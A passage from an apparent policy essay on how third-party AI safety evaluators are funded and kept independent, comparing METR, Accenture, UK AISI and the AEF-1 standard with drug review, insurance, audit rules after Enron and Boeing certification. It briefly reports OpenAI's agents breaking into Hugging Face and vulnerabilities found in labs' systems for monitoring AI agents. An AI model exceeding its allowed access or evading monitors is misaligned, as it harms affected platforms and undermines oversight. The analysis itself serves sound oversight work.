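The researchers raised the money for their pool themselves. A permanent system needs a regular source of money, most obviously a levy, which is a compulsory charge on every company in the industry. For example, five shuttle developers might each pay $200,000 a year into a fund. For each new shuttle, the transport regulator would pick a laboratory at random from an approved list and pay it a fixed fee. Failing a shuttle would not reduce a laboratory's chance of being picked again, so it would gain almost nothing by pleasing the developer.

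The laboratory now has a reason to please the regulator instead, because the regulator decides who stays on the list. If the regulator has promised the mayor a driverless line by spring, it may quietly drop a laboratory that keeps finding faults. An industry association could run the fund, but then the people choosing the evaluators would answer to the companies that the evaluators check. Either way, developers can still lobby together for a lower levy, though in an industry with hundreds of companies this is harder than threatening one laboratory with the loss of a contract. When only a handful of developers pay, as in frontier AI, one company's refusal could remove a large part of the budget.

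Random assignment also requires enough interchangeable evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, all measuring the same pollutants by the same procedures. AI evaluators are few and specialised, and a group that tests whether models deceive their users can't easily replace one that tests biological risks. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning evaluators for longer than a year in such cases. Evaluators would then start over with a new developer less often, but they would have longer to become friendly with the one they evaluate.

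### Drug companies that pay for drug review

The United States has funded a safety regulator this way for more than three decades. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, a company that wants to sell a new drug pays a fee to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In fiscal year 2026 the fee was about $4.7 million for an application with clinical data. The company owes the fee whether or not the agency approves the drug. The agency's own staff do the review, so the company cannot choose a different evaluator. Industry fees now cover well over half the cost of the FDA's drug review.

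In return, the FDA agreed to decide a set share of the industry's applications within a fixed number of months. The law expires every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance goals with the companies it regulates.

The median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, according to a 2002 report by the General Accounting Office, the auditor of Congress. Companies later withdrew 3.1% of the drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 for safety reasons, and 3.5% of those approved from 1993 to 2000, a difference that chance could easily explain. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Tomas Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access to drugs saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that proved unsafe led to the loss of at most 56,000.

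The deadlines themselves may have done some harm. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The odds of a later safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for the deadline approvals, but the estimate is imprecise because withdrawals are rare (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). FDA staff disputed the data, and Carpenter's team made corrections but stood by the conclusion. Difficult drugs may also take longer to review and cause more problems afterwards, which would produce the same pattern even if no review was rushed.

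An industry that funds its regulator plausibly gets to bargain over how the regulator works, although this evidence doesn't suggest that a company can buy an approval by paying the fee. An AI levy would have the same weakness if developers could negotiate how many weeks evaluators get with a new model. A legislature could reduce the problem by setting the levy for a long period and giving developers no say over the testing schedule.

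### State evaluators

Taxes can pay for the evaluation instead, and a state body can do the testing or choose who does. UK AISI is the best-known example in AI. It began in 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million of public money, and developers neither hire it nor pay it. UK AISI thinks third-party evaluations often have legitimacy because the evaluator has no conflict of interest and can choose which risks to test for. But it also considers the science too young for such evaluations, including its own, to certify that a system is safe.

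Governments have interests of their own. They want AI companies to invest in their countries, and they buy and use the companies' products. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in the same announcement it presented an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services. A harsh report on an Anthropic model could therefore embarrass the ministers who fund the institute, though this doesn't show that the agreement influenced any test.

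In the United States, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is an independent division of the Commerce Department. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Its budget may be as secure as before, but the arrangement threatens what IEEE calls managerial independence, because evaluators who report informally to politicians may learn which findings are welcome.

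Public funding doesn't end evaluators' dependence on companies for access either. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that safety testing still relies on companies voluntarily working with outsiders.

### Who pays the AI evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic chose the usual model, in which the developer pays, for one of its evaluators. It said it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, but conceded that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). A month later, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators need independence,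 among other things, and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

Accenture as a whole is large enough to afford losing Anthropic as a client, but Faculty, the specialist AI business within Accenture that leads the work, could find the loss much harder. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in customers trusting the models, whoever pays for the evaluation.

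Apollo Research also charges developers, and tries to limit the resulting conflicts of interest with rules. According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks for a fair market fee, refuses work where the pay depends on the outcome, and takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. These rules keep the fee for a current evaluation from depending on its result, but a dissatisfied developer may still give the next contract to another evaluator.

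METR relies on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also can't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its supporters include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and UK AISI. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. With that much funding, METR can easily refuse a developer's fee, and having many donors makes it harder for any one of them to dictate terms.

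Developers still give METR free tokens, the units in which companies bill for the use of their models, and METR says it uses significant amounts of them. Its co-founder Beth Barnes wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that several labs provide free access for METR's research even when it isn't running an evaluation for them. If a developer withdrew the tokens, METR could presumably use some of the $71 million to buy access to public models, though not to unreleased ones.

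Donors also have a conflict of interest. They decide which evaluators exist and how large they become, and a donor who gives because AI seems dangerous may be more interested in alarming findings than in dull ones. This could put pressure on evaluators in the opposite direction from a developer's. Relying on one big donor makes this worse. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress and builds benchmarks. Its *Our funding* lists a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, which had also given the group $8.5 million in April 2025.

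### Shared donors and a shared movement

Critics say that placing a charity between the developer and the evaluator does little to separate them. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, examined the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that had published an open letter asking AI companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Many of its members grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good and treats AI risk as one of its main causes. Bak-Coleman describes billionaires who both invest in AI companies and fund charities, which in turn set up evaluators, and staff who move among the companies, charities and evaluators. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, previously worked at OpenAI and at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds also support METR.

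Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell, and charities tied to oil money funded the evaluators. Most would probably be suspicious, even if nobody could point to a dishonest report. The comparison works well for a donor who owns shares in an AI company and would lose money if a report hurt it. It works less well for a donor who has no such stake and fears AI, because few people fund oil research in the hope of slowing the oil industry down. Belonging to the same movement might make evaluators too trusting of old friends at the labs and too ready to believe in catastrophe, and critics should say which of these biases worries them.

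Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also disclosed that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges adds that METR has too few people for the task and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some White House officials and AI executives also see the existing evaluators as too closely tied to the top companies. For example, METR investigated after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

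METR replied that it takes no money from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Curi also reports that AI companies and safety officials more generally say the research community has always been small and that people from the labs are well suited to evaluating models. That explains why the ties exist, and it would be a good reason to accept some of them if the alternative were evaluators who didn't understand the systems, but the ties could still do harm.

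Neither side has evidence on whether these connections change findings. METR has published work that must have been unwelcome to the labs, including vulnerabilities its staff found in the systems OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own AI agents. This shows that METR is willing to report problems, but a reader can't tell whether it would have reported more, or in stronger words, without the friendships. A levy or tax would address the complaint about shared donors, but not the shared offices, marriages and former colleagues.

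### Making an insurer bear the loss

Several recent US bills would let developers choose and pay licensed private verifiers. The AI Frontiers essay *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that this gives the verifiers a conflict of interest. It proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, so that insurers would lose their own money if they underestimated the risk. The developer would pay the insurer, and the insurer would examine the developer or hire an evaluator to do it.

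Suppose an insurer covers a shuttle developer against a $10 million claim, and a laboratory puts the chance of such a claim at 1% a year. The expected cost is $100,000 a year, so the insurer charges a little more than that. If the laboratory has missed that the shuttle brakes late at dusk, and the real chance is 5%, the expected cost is $500,000 and the insurer loses about $400,000 a year on average. The insurer therefore wants a laboratory that finds faults, but not one that invents them, because an inflated premium would send the developer to a competitor. The developer can save up to $400,000 a year on its premium by fixing the brakes. No other arrangement in this section gives whoever hires the evaluator such a direct financial reason to want the right answer.

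Having insurers appoint and pay the evaluator works best when accidents are frequent enough to measure and small enough for insurers to cover, but the worst AI accidents may be too rare and too large. For example, if a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage, the expected loss is $500 million a year. If the policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer's expected cost is only $1 million a year. The insurer bears 0.2% of the expected damage and will limit its spending on evaluation accordingly. Removing the cap wouldn't help much, since an insurer with $20 billion in capital can't pay $500 billion, and the developer probably can't pay the rest.

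The rarity of disasters also makes it hard to set the premium. If the true chance of disaster is 1% a year, there is an 82% chance of going 20 years without one. If the true chance is 0.1%, there is a 98% chance. Twenty years without a disaster would barely help an insurer tell these cases apart, and no AI model stays in use that long. The insurer has to rely on evaluators' judgement, and where judgements differ widely, the insurer with the most optimistic one offers the lowest premium and gets the business. The developer is then shopping for leniency again, this time among insurers. The optimistic insurer may eventually lose money on its mistake, but its managers could collect bonuses for many years before that happens.

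Insurers normally limit their risk by covering many customers whose accidents are unrelated, but a flaw in a widely used AI model could lead thousands of businesses to file claims in the same week.

Nuclear power has had a similar problem since the 1950s. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, operators must buy private insurance, now $500 million per site. Beyond that, all reactor operators share the cost up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Their liability ends there, and Congress decides what happens to larger losses. Insurers do inspect the plants, but the government never left reactor safety to them. A similar division could work for AI, with insurers pricing the common and moderate harms and a public regulator responsible for the disasters they can't cover.

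Even for the smaller harms, an insurer wants to reduce its payouts, which differs slightly from reducing harm. It saves nothing by preventing damage that no court would blame on the developer. It also has good reason to keep an evaluator's findings confidential, because a published list of known faults would help future claimants win.

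## Rules that limit ties between evaluator and developer

Most laws that require an outside check let the developer choose and pay its evaluator but ban other ties between them. Accounting has the longest list of such bans and the most research on whether they help. The United States adopted several of these bans after Enron, an energy trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

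Enron hid debts and losses in partnerships, some of which its finance chief ran. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. The $27 million covered consulting, tax work and some tasks that only an auditor can do. The Powers report, a 2002 inquiry by a committee of Enron's board, found that Andersen had billed $5.7 million for advice on the partnerships. Andersen was therefore auditing accounts that rested partly on its own advice, which is a clear self-review threat.

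In February 2001 senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an internal email, they discussed the conflicts of interest of Enron's finance chief, noted that fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep the client. A month later, after Enron complained, Andersen stopped one of its accounting experts, who had objected to some of Enron's methods, from advising on the company.

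None of this shows that the consulting fees made the auditor more lenient. An auditor afraid of losing $25 million a year in audit fees has enough reason to be lenient without another $27 million in consulting fees. Congress nevertheless used a good part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to restrict auditors' other ties to their clients, and it left companies paying for their own audits.

### Shares, fees and dependence on one client

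The simplest rule is that evaluators may not own part of the company they check. If a shuttle inspector holds $200,000 of the developer's shares and an honest, unfavorable report would cut their price by 15%, writing it would cost the inspector $30,000. US rules bar an audit firm, the staff who could influence an audit, and their immediate families from holding shares in the client. Even a rule this simple can be widely broken. In 2000, an inquiry required by the SEC at PricewaterhouseCoopers found 8,064 violations of the independence rules, mostly forbidden investments. Almost half of the firm's 2,698 US partners admitted to at least one violation.

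Bans on fees that depend on the result are nearly universal. For example, a laboratory may not charge $100,000 for a pass and $20,000 for a fail. But as with Apollo Research's norms, the developer can still decide whether to hire the laboratory again based on whether it liked the report.

A cap on income from any one client helps a little more, because it limits how much an evaluator can lose by offending that client. Under the accountants' international code, if a listed client supplies more than 15% of a firm's total fees for five years in a row, the firm must give up the audit. Frontier AI has too few developers for such a cap to work well. An evaluator whose whole income came equally from five developers would get 20% from each, and it would need at least seven to keep each one's share below 15%.

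The cap can also apply at the wrong level. Enron's $52 million in fees was less than 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9.3 billion. But Enron was the main client of the partner who led the audit, and losing it would have hurt that partner far more than the firm.

### Consulting for the same client

Sarbanes-Oxley lists eight kinds of service that an auditor may not sell to a company it audits. They include bookkeeping, designing accounting systems, valuing assets and internal auditing, a service Andersen had provided to Enron. An auditor may still give tax advice if the client's audit committee approves it in advance.

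Supporters of the ban argue that consulting makes a client more valuable to keep, and that a firm will struggle to criticise a system it designed. Opponents argue that auditors learn how a company works by consulting for it. For example, a laboratory that helped tune the shuttle's brakes knows where they are weak, but may be reluctant to report it.

In 2001, the SEC began requiring companies to publish what they paid their auditors, which allowed researchers to study whether consulting fees affected auditors' work. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson (2002) studied about 3,000 companies and found that those buying more consulting from their auditors showed more signs of managing their profits, such as just meeting analysts' forecasts. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam (2002) studied companies in financial distress and found that auditors who earned more from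 consulting were no less likely to warn that the client might fail.

Both studies rely on indirect signs of a bad audit. William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz (2004) used a more direct sign, whether the company later had to correct its accounts. They obtained unpublished fee data from large audit firms for the years before Congress banned auditors from designing their clients' accounting systems or doing their internal audits. Fees for those two services had no consistent relationship with corrections. Companies that bought tax services from their auditor had fewer corrections.

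That last result may only mean that careful companies buy more tax advice. Clive Lennox (2016) ran a better test using a rule change from the mid-2000s, when the US audit regulator restricted some of the tax services that auditors could sell to their clients. He compared companies that had to cut back with companies that the change barely affected. Purchases of tax services fell, but audit quality did not measurably change.

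The evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley ban on consulting by auditors improved audits is weak. The law also introduced government inspection of audit firms and made executives vouch for their accounts, all within a few years, so a simple comparison of audits before and after 2002 can't isolate the ban's effect. The ban may still be worth having for the sake of appearance, because an investor who learns that the auditor designed a company's accounting system can't tell whether this compromised the audit.

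### Rotation

Rotation rules are meant to keep auditors from becoming too familiar with the companies they audit. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the partner leading an audit to be replaced after five years, but the audit firm can stay for decades. The European Union generally requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, though this period can be extended.

The strongest evidence for changing the partner comes from China, where Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang (2014) could see how often auditors made companies correct their draft accounts. Corrections were more frequent in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The increase in the last year came before the new partner arrived, but a partner who knows that a colleague will soon read the files has a reason to fix problems in them first, much as Gujarat's auditors reported more accurately when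 they expected a back-check.

American results on partner rotation are less encouraging. Using data from the US audit regulator, Brandon Gipper, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz (2021) found no sign that audits got worse over a partner's five-year term, and little benefit when a new partner took over. There may have been no problem for rotation to solve, or firms may prepare handovers so carefully that the new partner adopts the previous partner's view.

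Replacing the whole audit firm costs more than replacing individual auditors. Italy has required companies to change firms at least every nine years since 1975. Mara Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that new Italian auditors worked about 17% more hours in their first year while charging about 16% less. They also found that the quality of the audited profits was lower in the first three years than later. The new firm may have been more independent, but it knew less about its client at first. A new AI evaluator would probably have the same problem, and developers would have fewer firms to rotate among.

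### Changing sides

An evaluator who hopes to work for the developer already has a tie to it. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an audit firm cannot audit a company if one of the company's top financial executives worked on its audit for that firm within the past year. A separate US audit standard requires an auditor who starts discussing a job with a client to tell the firm, which must take that person off the audit at once.

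Studies of credit rating analysts show how the prospect of a job can affect an evaluator's judgment. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia (2016) found that analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had been rating had, in their last months at the agency, rated those companies more generously than other agencies did. Elisabeth Kempf (2020), however, found that investment banks tended to hire the more accurate analysts, so hope of a job could also make an analyst more careful. The results may differ because a company gains directly from a generous rating of itself, whereas a bank may be looking for skill.

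Because the field is small, a two-year waiting period between working at a frontier lab and evaluating one would also exclude many of the people who know how the systems work.

### Why disclosure can backfire

Where the drawbacks of a ban would be too great, rule-makers usually ask evaluators to disclose their ties so that readers can make allowance for them. This assumes that readers know how much allowance to make and that disclosing a tie does not change the evaluator's advice.

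Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested both assumptions in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), an experiment with 147 students. Half of the students, the estimators, saw jars of coins briefly from a distance, guessed what each jar was worth, and earned more for accurate guesses. The other half, the advisers, could look at the jars closely and suggested values to the estimators. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed high, and the researchers disclosed this incentive to only some of the estimators.

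| What the adviser earned more for | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High guesses, without disclosure | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High guesses, with disclosure | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made the advice worse, because advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $4.00 more when the estimator knew about the conflict. Estimators became more sceptical, and the gap between suggestion and guess grew from $3.35 to $6.02, but that extra $2.67 didn't make up for the extra $4.00. With disclosure, estimators' guesses were further from the true values and they earned less, while advisers earned more.

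The researchers suggest that some advisers may exaggerate on purpose, to offset how much they expect estimators to discount their advice. Others may feel freer to exaggerate once they have given a warning, since anyone who takes the advice now does so at their own risk. Estimators find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it, and even if they know the advice is biased, they don't know by how much. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found the same pattern in 2011 with house prices instead of coins.

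Later experiments found conditions under which disclosing a conflict of interest works better. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) found that disclosure reduced bias when the people receiving the advice could pay to punish the adviser. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to have a conflict, and many who knew they would have to disclose it turned it down so that they would have nothing to declare. However, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that disclosure can make people follow advice they trust less, because refusing it would look like an accusation. This pressure eased when they could decide in private.

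A safety evaluation has many readers, some of them experts, and the evaluator has a reputation to lose, unlike the two strangers in the coin-guessing experiment. Disclosing a tie probably helps most when the evaluator can still end it, or when a regulator or buyer can reject the report because of it. If everyone will use the report anyway, a disclosure at the end is closer to the one in the experiment.

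### What the new laws ban

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year. The auditor must have no conflicts of interest with the platform. In particular, it may not have sold the platform non-audit services "related to the matters audited" in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to for 12 months after it. It may not do these audits for the same platform for more than ten consecutive years, and its fee may not depend on the result.

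The restriction applies only to services "related to the matters audited". A firm that advised a platform on removing illegal posts can't audit how the platform removes them, but a firm that installed its payroll system probably can, even if the payroll contract is worth ten times the audit.

Illinois has the first American law to require audits of frontier AI developers. The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audit requirement starts a year later and covers developers that make the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. California and New York require developers to describe how they use outside assessors, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls a self-described commitment,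 not an audit mandate.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the developer to "retain a third party" every year, so the developer chooses the auditor and may also pay it. The developer may not hire an auditor if either of them "has a financial interest in the other party", and payment may not depend on the results. The act does not require a waiting period or rotation, cap income from one client, or include a separate rule on consulting.

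A lot therefore depends on what counts as a financial interest, a term that isn't in the act's list of definitions. Shares clearly count. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) reads the clause as banning any financial interest other than payment for the audit, which might cover a large consulting contract. A narrower reading would cover only ownership and loans. Free use of a developer's models, which METR accepts, might or might not count.

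The act also treats people differently from firms. The auditor's report must list any conflicts of interest of the staff who worked on it, but no clause expressly bars staff with conflicts from the audit. The act requires auditors to have experience with experts in frontier model safety, many of whom have worked for the developers.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a looser clause. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their most capable models for systemic risks, meaning harms on the scale of a whole society. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full risk assessment. A developer can also skip it after searching for a qualified evaluator and failing to find one. The code's example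 of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives the developer some control over whether the search succeeds. A developer that offers a low fee, two weeks of access and a strict confidentiality agreement may well get no suitable replies.

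Article 37 names forbidden ties, while the code's clause describes a qualified evaluator in terms of expertise, information security and confidentiality. The EU's AI Office is now trying to define independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that the office presented a proposal in July 2026 for scoring evaluators on qualification and independence, and that experts from 19 organisations discussed it. Evaluators should be free from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence". Taken literally, this would exclude any evaluator that depends on the developer's fees for its income. A score allows for degrees, so an evaluator with one client could rank below one with ten.

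### The evaluators' own standard

AI evaluators have also written rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, the group of twelve organisations whose donors Bak-Coleman criticised, published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025. Transluce, a nonprofit that investigates how AI models behave, founded and chairs the Forum, according to its *Governance* page. Under AEF-1, the developer must not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. The evaluator must also disclose its potential conflicts of interest, and a checklist covers particular ones.

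*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026, is stricter. Under its conditions, AI companies should not own or govern the organisations they embed, or have "other significant commercial business with them", and no payment may depend on the findings. The letter also calls for evaluators' funding to remain reliable after an unflattering report.

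| Tie | US company audits | DSA Article 37 | Illinois act | AI Evaluator Forum letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Ban | General ban on conflicts of interest | Ban in both directions | AI companies may not own the evaluator |
| Fee that depends on the result | Ban | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| Other work for the client | Ban on eight named services | Ban on related services, 12 months before and after | No separate rule | No other significant business |
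| Long service | New lead partner after five years | New audit firm after ten years | No rule | No rule |
| Changing sides | One-year wait for some jobs | No specific rule | No rule | No rule |

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) looked for gaps in AEF-1. The checklist includes a question about whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. Someone who left the developer last month or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months.

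METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic. According to Bak-Coleman, who cites METR's own disclosures, one of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time, yet METR correctly recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman also describes a METR report that evaluated OpenAI with the help of a researcher who had recently left the company, which the report's AEF-1 checklist didn't show.

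These cases don't show that anyone softened a finding, and a former employee might be harder on an old employer than a stranger would be. AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts could also cover job talks, though no question on the checklist mentions them. But people filling in a checklist tend to answer only the questions on it. Adding one about the past four years and one about job offers would take almost no effort. For job talks, disclosure is also a weaker remedy than taking the person off the work, as accountants do.

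Bak-Coleman's other main complaint is that AEF-1 bars control by the developer under evaluation but not by its rivals. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but doesn't forbid the work. Bak-Coleman notes that it's unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A small stake probably gives it none.

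Scale AI is a stronger example. It sells training data to AI developers and also ranks their models, and in February 2025 the US government's AI safety institute chose it as its first approved outside evaluator. Four months later, Meta bought 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive. Scale said it remained independent and would protect its customers' data, but OpenAI wound down its work with the company. If OpenAI had hired Scale as an auditor, the Illinois act's ban on financial interests would not obviously have applied, because the interest belonged to Meta, a rival. The Forum's position would rule Scale out more clearly, since its letter objects to ownership by any frontier AI company.

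### FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over an undisclosed tie in AI evaluation concerns FrontierMath, a mathematics test that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Its problems were unpublished and hard enough to occupy specialists for hours or days. The test measured capability rather than safety, but developers and regulators use capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. The same day, Epoch AI revised its paper to mention OpenAI's support.

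The details came out in January 2025, after an anonymous post on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, and it could see most of the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six major contributors had not known about OpenAI's exclusive access, and that most of them weren't sure they would have taken part if they had.

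Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, admitted that it should have bargained harder for the right to tell contributors about its partnership with OpenAI, which the contract had kept it from disclosing until around o3's launch. Epoch AI also said that OpenAI had verbally promised not to train on the FrontierMath problems, and that it was preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, said that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide o3's development and had downloaded the problems only long after finalizing the training data.

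In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, and it scored about 10%. OpenAI's earlier score of 25% could still be accurate, because OpenAI had used a different version of the model and more computing power, and the set of problems had changed in between. The difference still shows why the tie mattered, because when the first score appeared, OpenAI had paid for the test, held the answers and run the model itself, and nobody outside could repeat the result.

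AEF-1 didn't exist yet, but its disclosure rule would have covered the funding. The evaluator couldn't have complied, because it had agreed by contract to keep its funder secret.

### Evaluators with other business

Some evaluators earn money from products. Transluce, for example, lists a tool called Docent for analysing what AI agents do. Selling such a tool to a few universities would hardly matter, but if a frontier developer became its biggest customer, the developer could punish a bad report by cancelling its subscription while keeping the evaluation contract. The Forum's letter would forbid this business relationship if it were "significant", but doesn't define the word. A numerical limit, such as 5% of the evaluator's income, would be easier to enforce.

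Accenture's ties to Anthropic are much larger. In December 2025 the two companies set up a joint business group to sell Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to large organisations, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. Stanciuc reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. On 18 September 2026 Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. The Forum published its letter the same day, and the arrangement seems unlikely to meet the letter's condition on other business.

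Anthropic presents Accenture's experience as an advantage, because a firm that installs AI for businesses and governments knows how they use it. Anthropic also says that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that it remains responsible for its models' safety. The point about experience is fair, but a firm that uses the product and sells it to clients has a user's stake in the result, and the standards bodies' definition of a third party excludes users as well as developers.

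Anthropic's own test for evaluators rules out both financial and operational dependence. It is unclear whether Accenture meets the operational part, now that so many of its programmers use Claude Code.

US rules let an auditor buy a client's product as an ordinary customer, but not go into business with the client. In the 1990s Ernst & Young audited PeopleSoft, a business software company, while its consultants installed PeopleSoft's products for clients and the two firms promoted each other's services. In 2004 an SEC judge barred Ernst & Young from taking on new listed audit clients for six months over this relationship. The firm maintained that the relationship was proper, and nobody had alleged that PeopleSoft's accounts were wrong. Under a similar rule, Accenture could keep its Claude Code subscription, but it would have to choose between selling Claude with Anthropic and evaluating it.

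## When the developer's own employees certify for the regulator

An employee of the developer would fail most of the independence rules that accountants follow. Yet for more than 50 years, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, has relied on manufacturers' own engineers to help certify aircraft. These engineers approve designs on the government's behalf while drawing a salary from the company that wants the approval. Investigators examined this arrangement closely after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

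### How delegation works

A manufacturer that wants to sell a new airliner needs a type certificate, the FAA's approval of the design. To get one, it submits certification plans listing the rules that apply to each part of the aircraft and the tests or analyses that will show compliance. The FAA then decides which approvals to handle itself and which to delegate to an authorised unit inside the manufacturer. It should handle whatever is new or critical to safety and delegate familiar, low-risk work.

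The manufacturer's engineers run the tests and write up the evidence. For delegated work, another employee, called an authorised representative, decides on the FAA's behalf whether the evidence meets the rule. The FAA reviews some of these decisions, depending on the risk, and issues the type certificate itself. Each finished aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate before delivery, and the FAA can delegate the task of issuing it.

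Boeing had about 1,500 representatives, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Boeing paid and supervised them, so they lacked what IEEE calls managerial independence. The FAA used to choose such engineers itself. Under rules adopted in 2005, Boeing chose them and the FAA could veto its choices, as Kitroeff, Gelles and Nicas (2019) explain in *The Roots of Boeing's 737 Max Crisis*.

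The 2005 rules also ended representatives' regular dealings with a contact at the FAA. Boeing's managers and advisers now passed issues on to the agency, and representatives could approach it directly only to clarify a technical method. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, about one for every 60 representatives. An engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that designees used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

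### The case for delegation

Certifying an airliner takes a huge number of decisions, and the people who know a new system best usually work for the company that designed it. The FAA has trouble matching industry salaries, so it couldn't easily hire enough of them. The FAA and regulators in other countries delegate some of the work to company employees for these reasons. The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told Congress in 2019 that delegation is "not self-certification", because the agency keeps strict oversight (Fox Business' *FAA delegated portions of Boeing’s Max Jet review to company*). FAA staff spent 110,000 hours on the MAX and flew on or supported 297 test flights.

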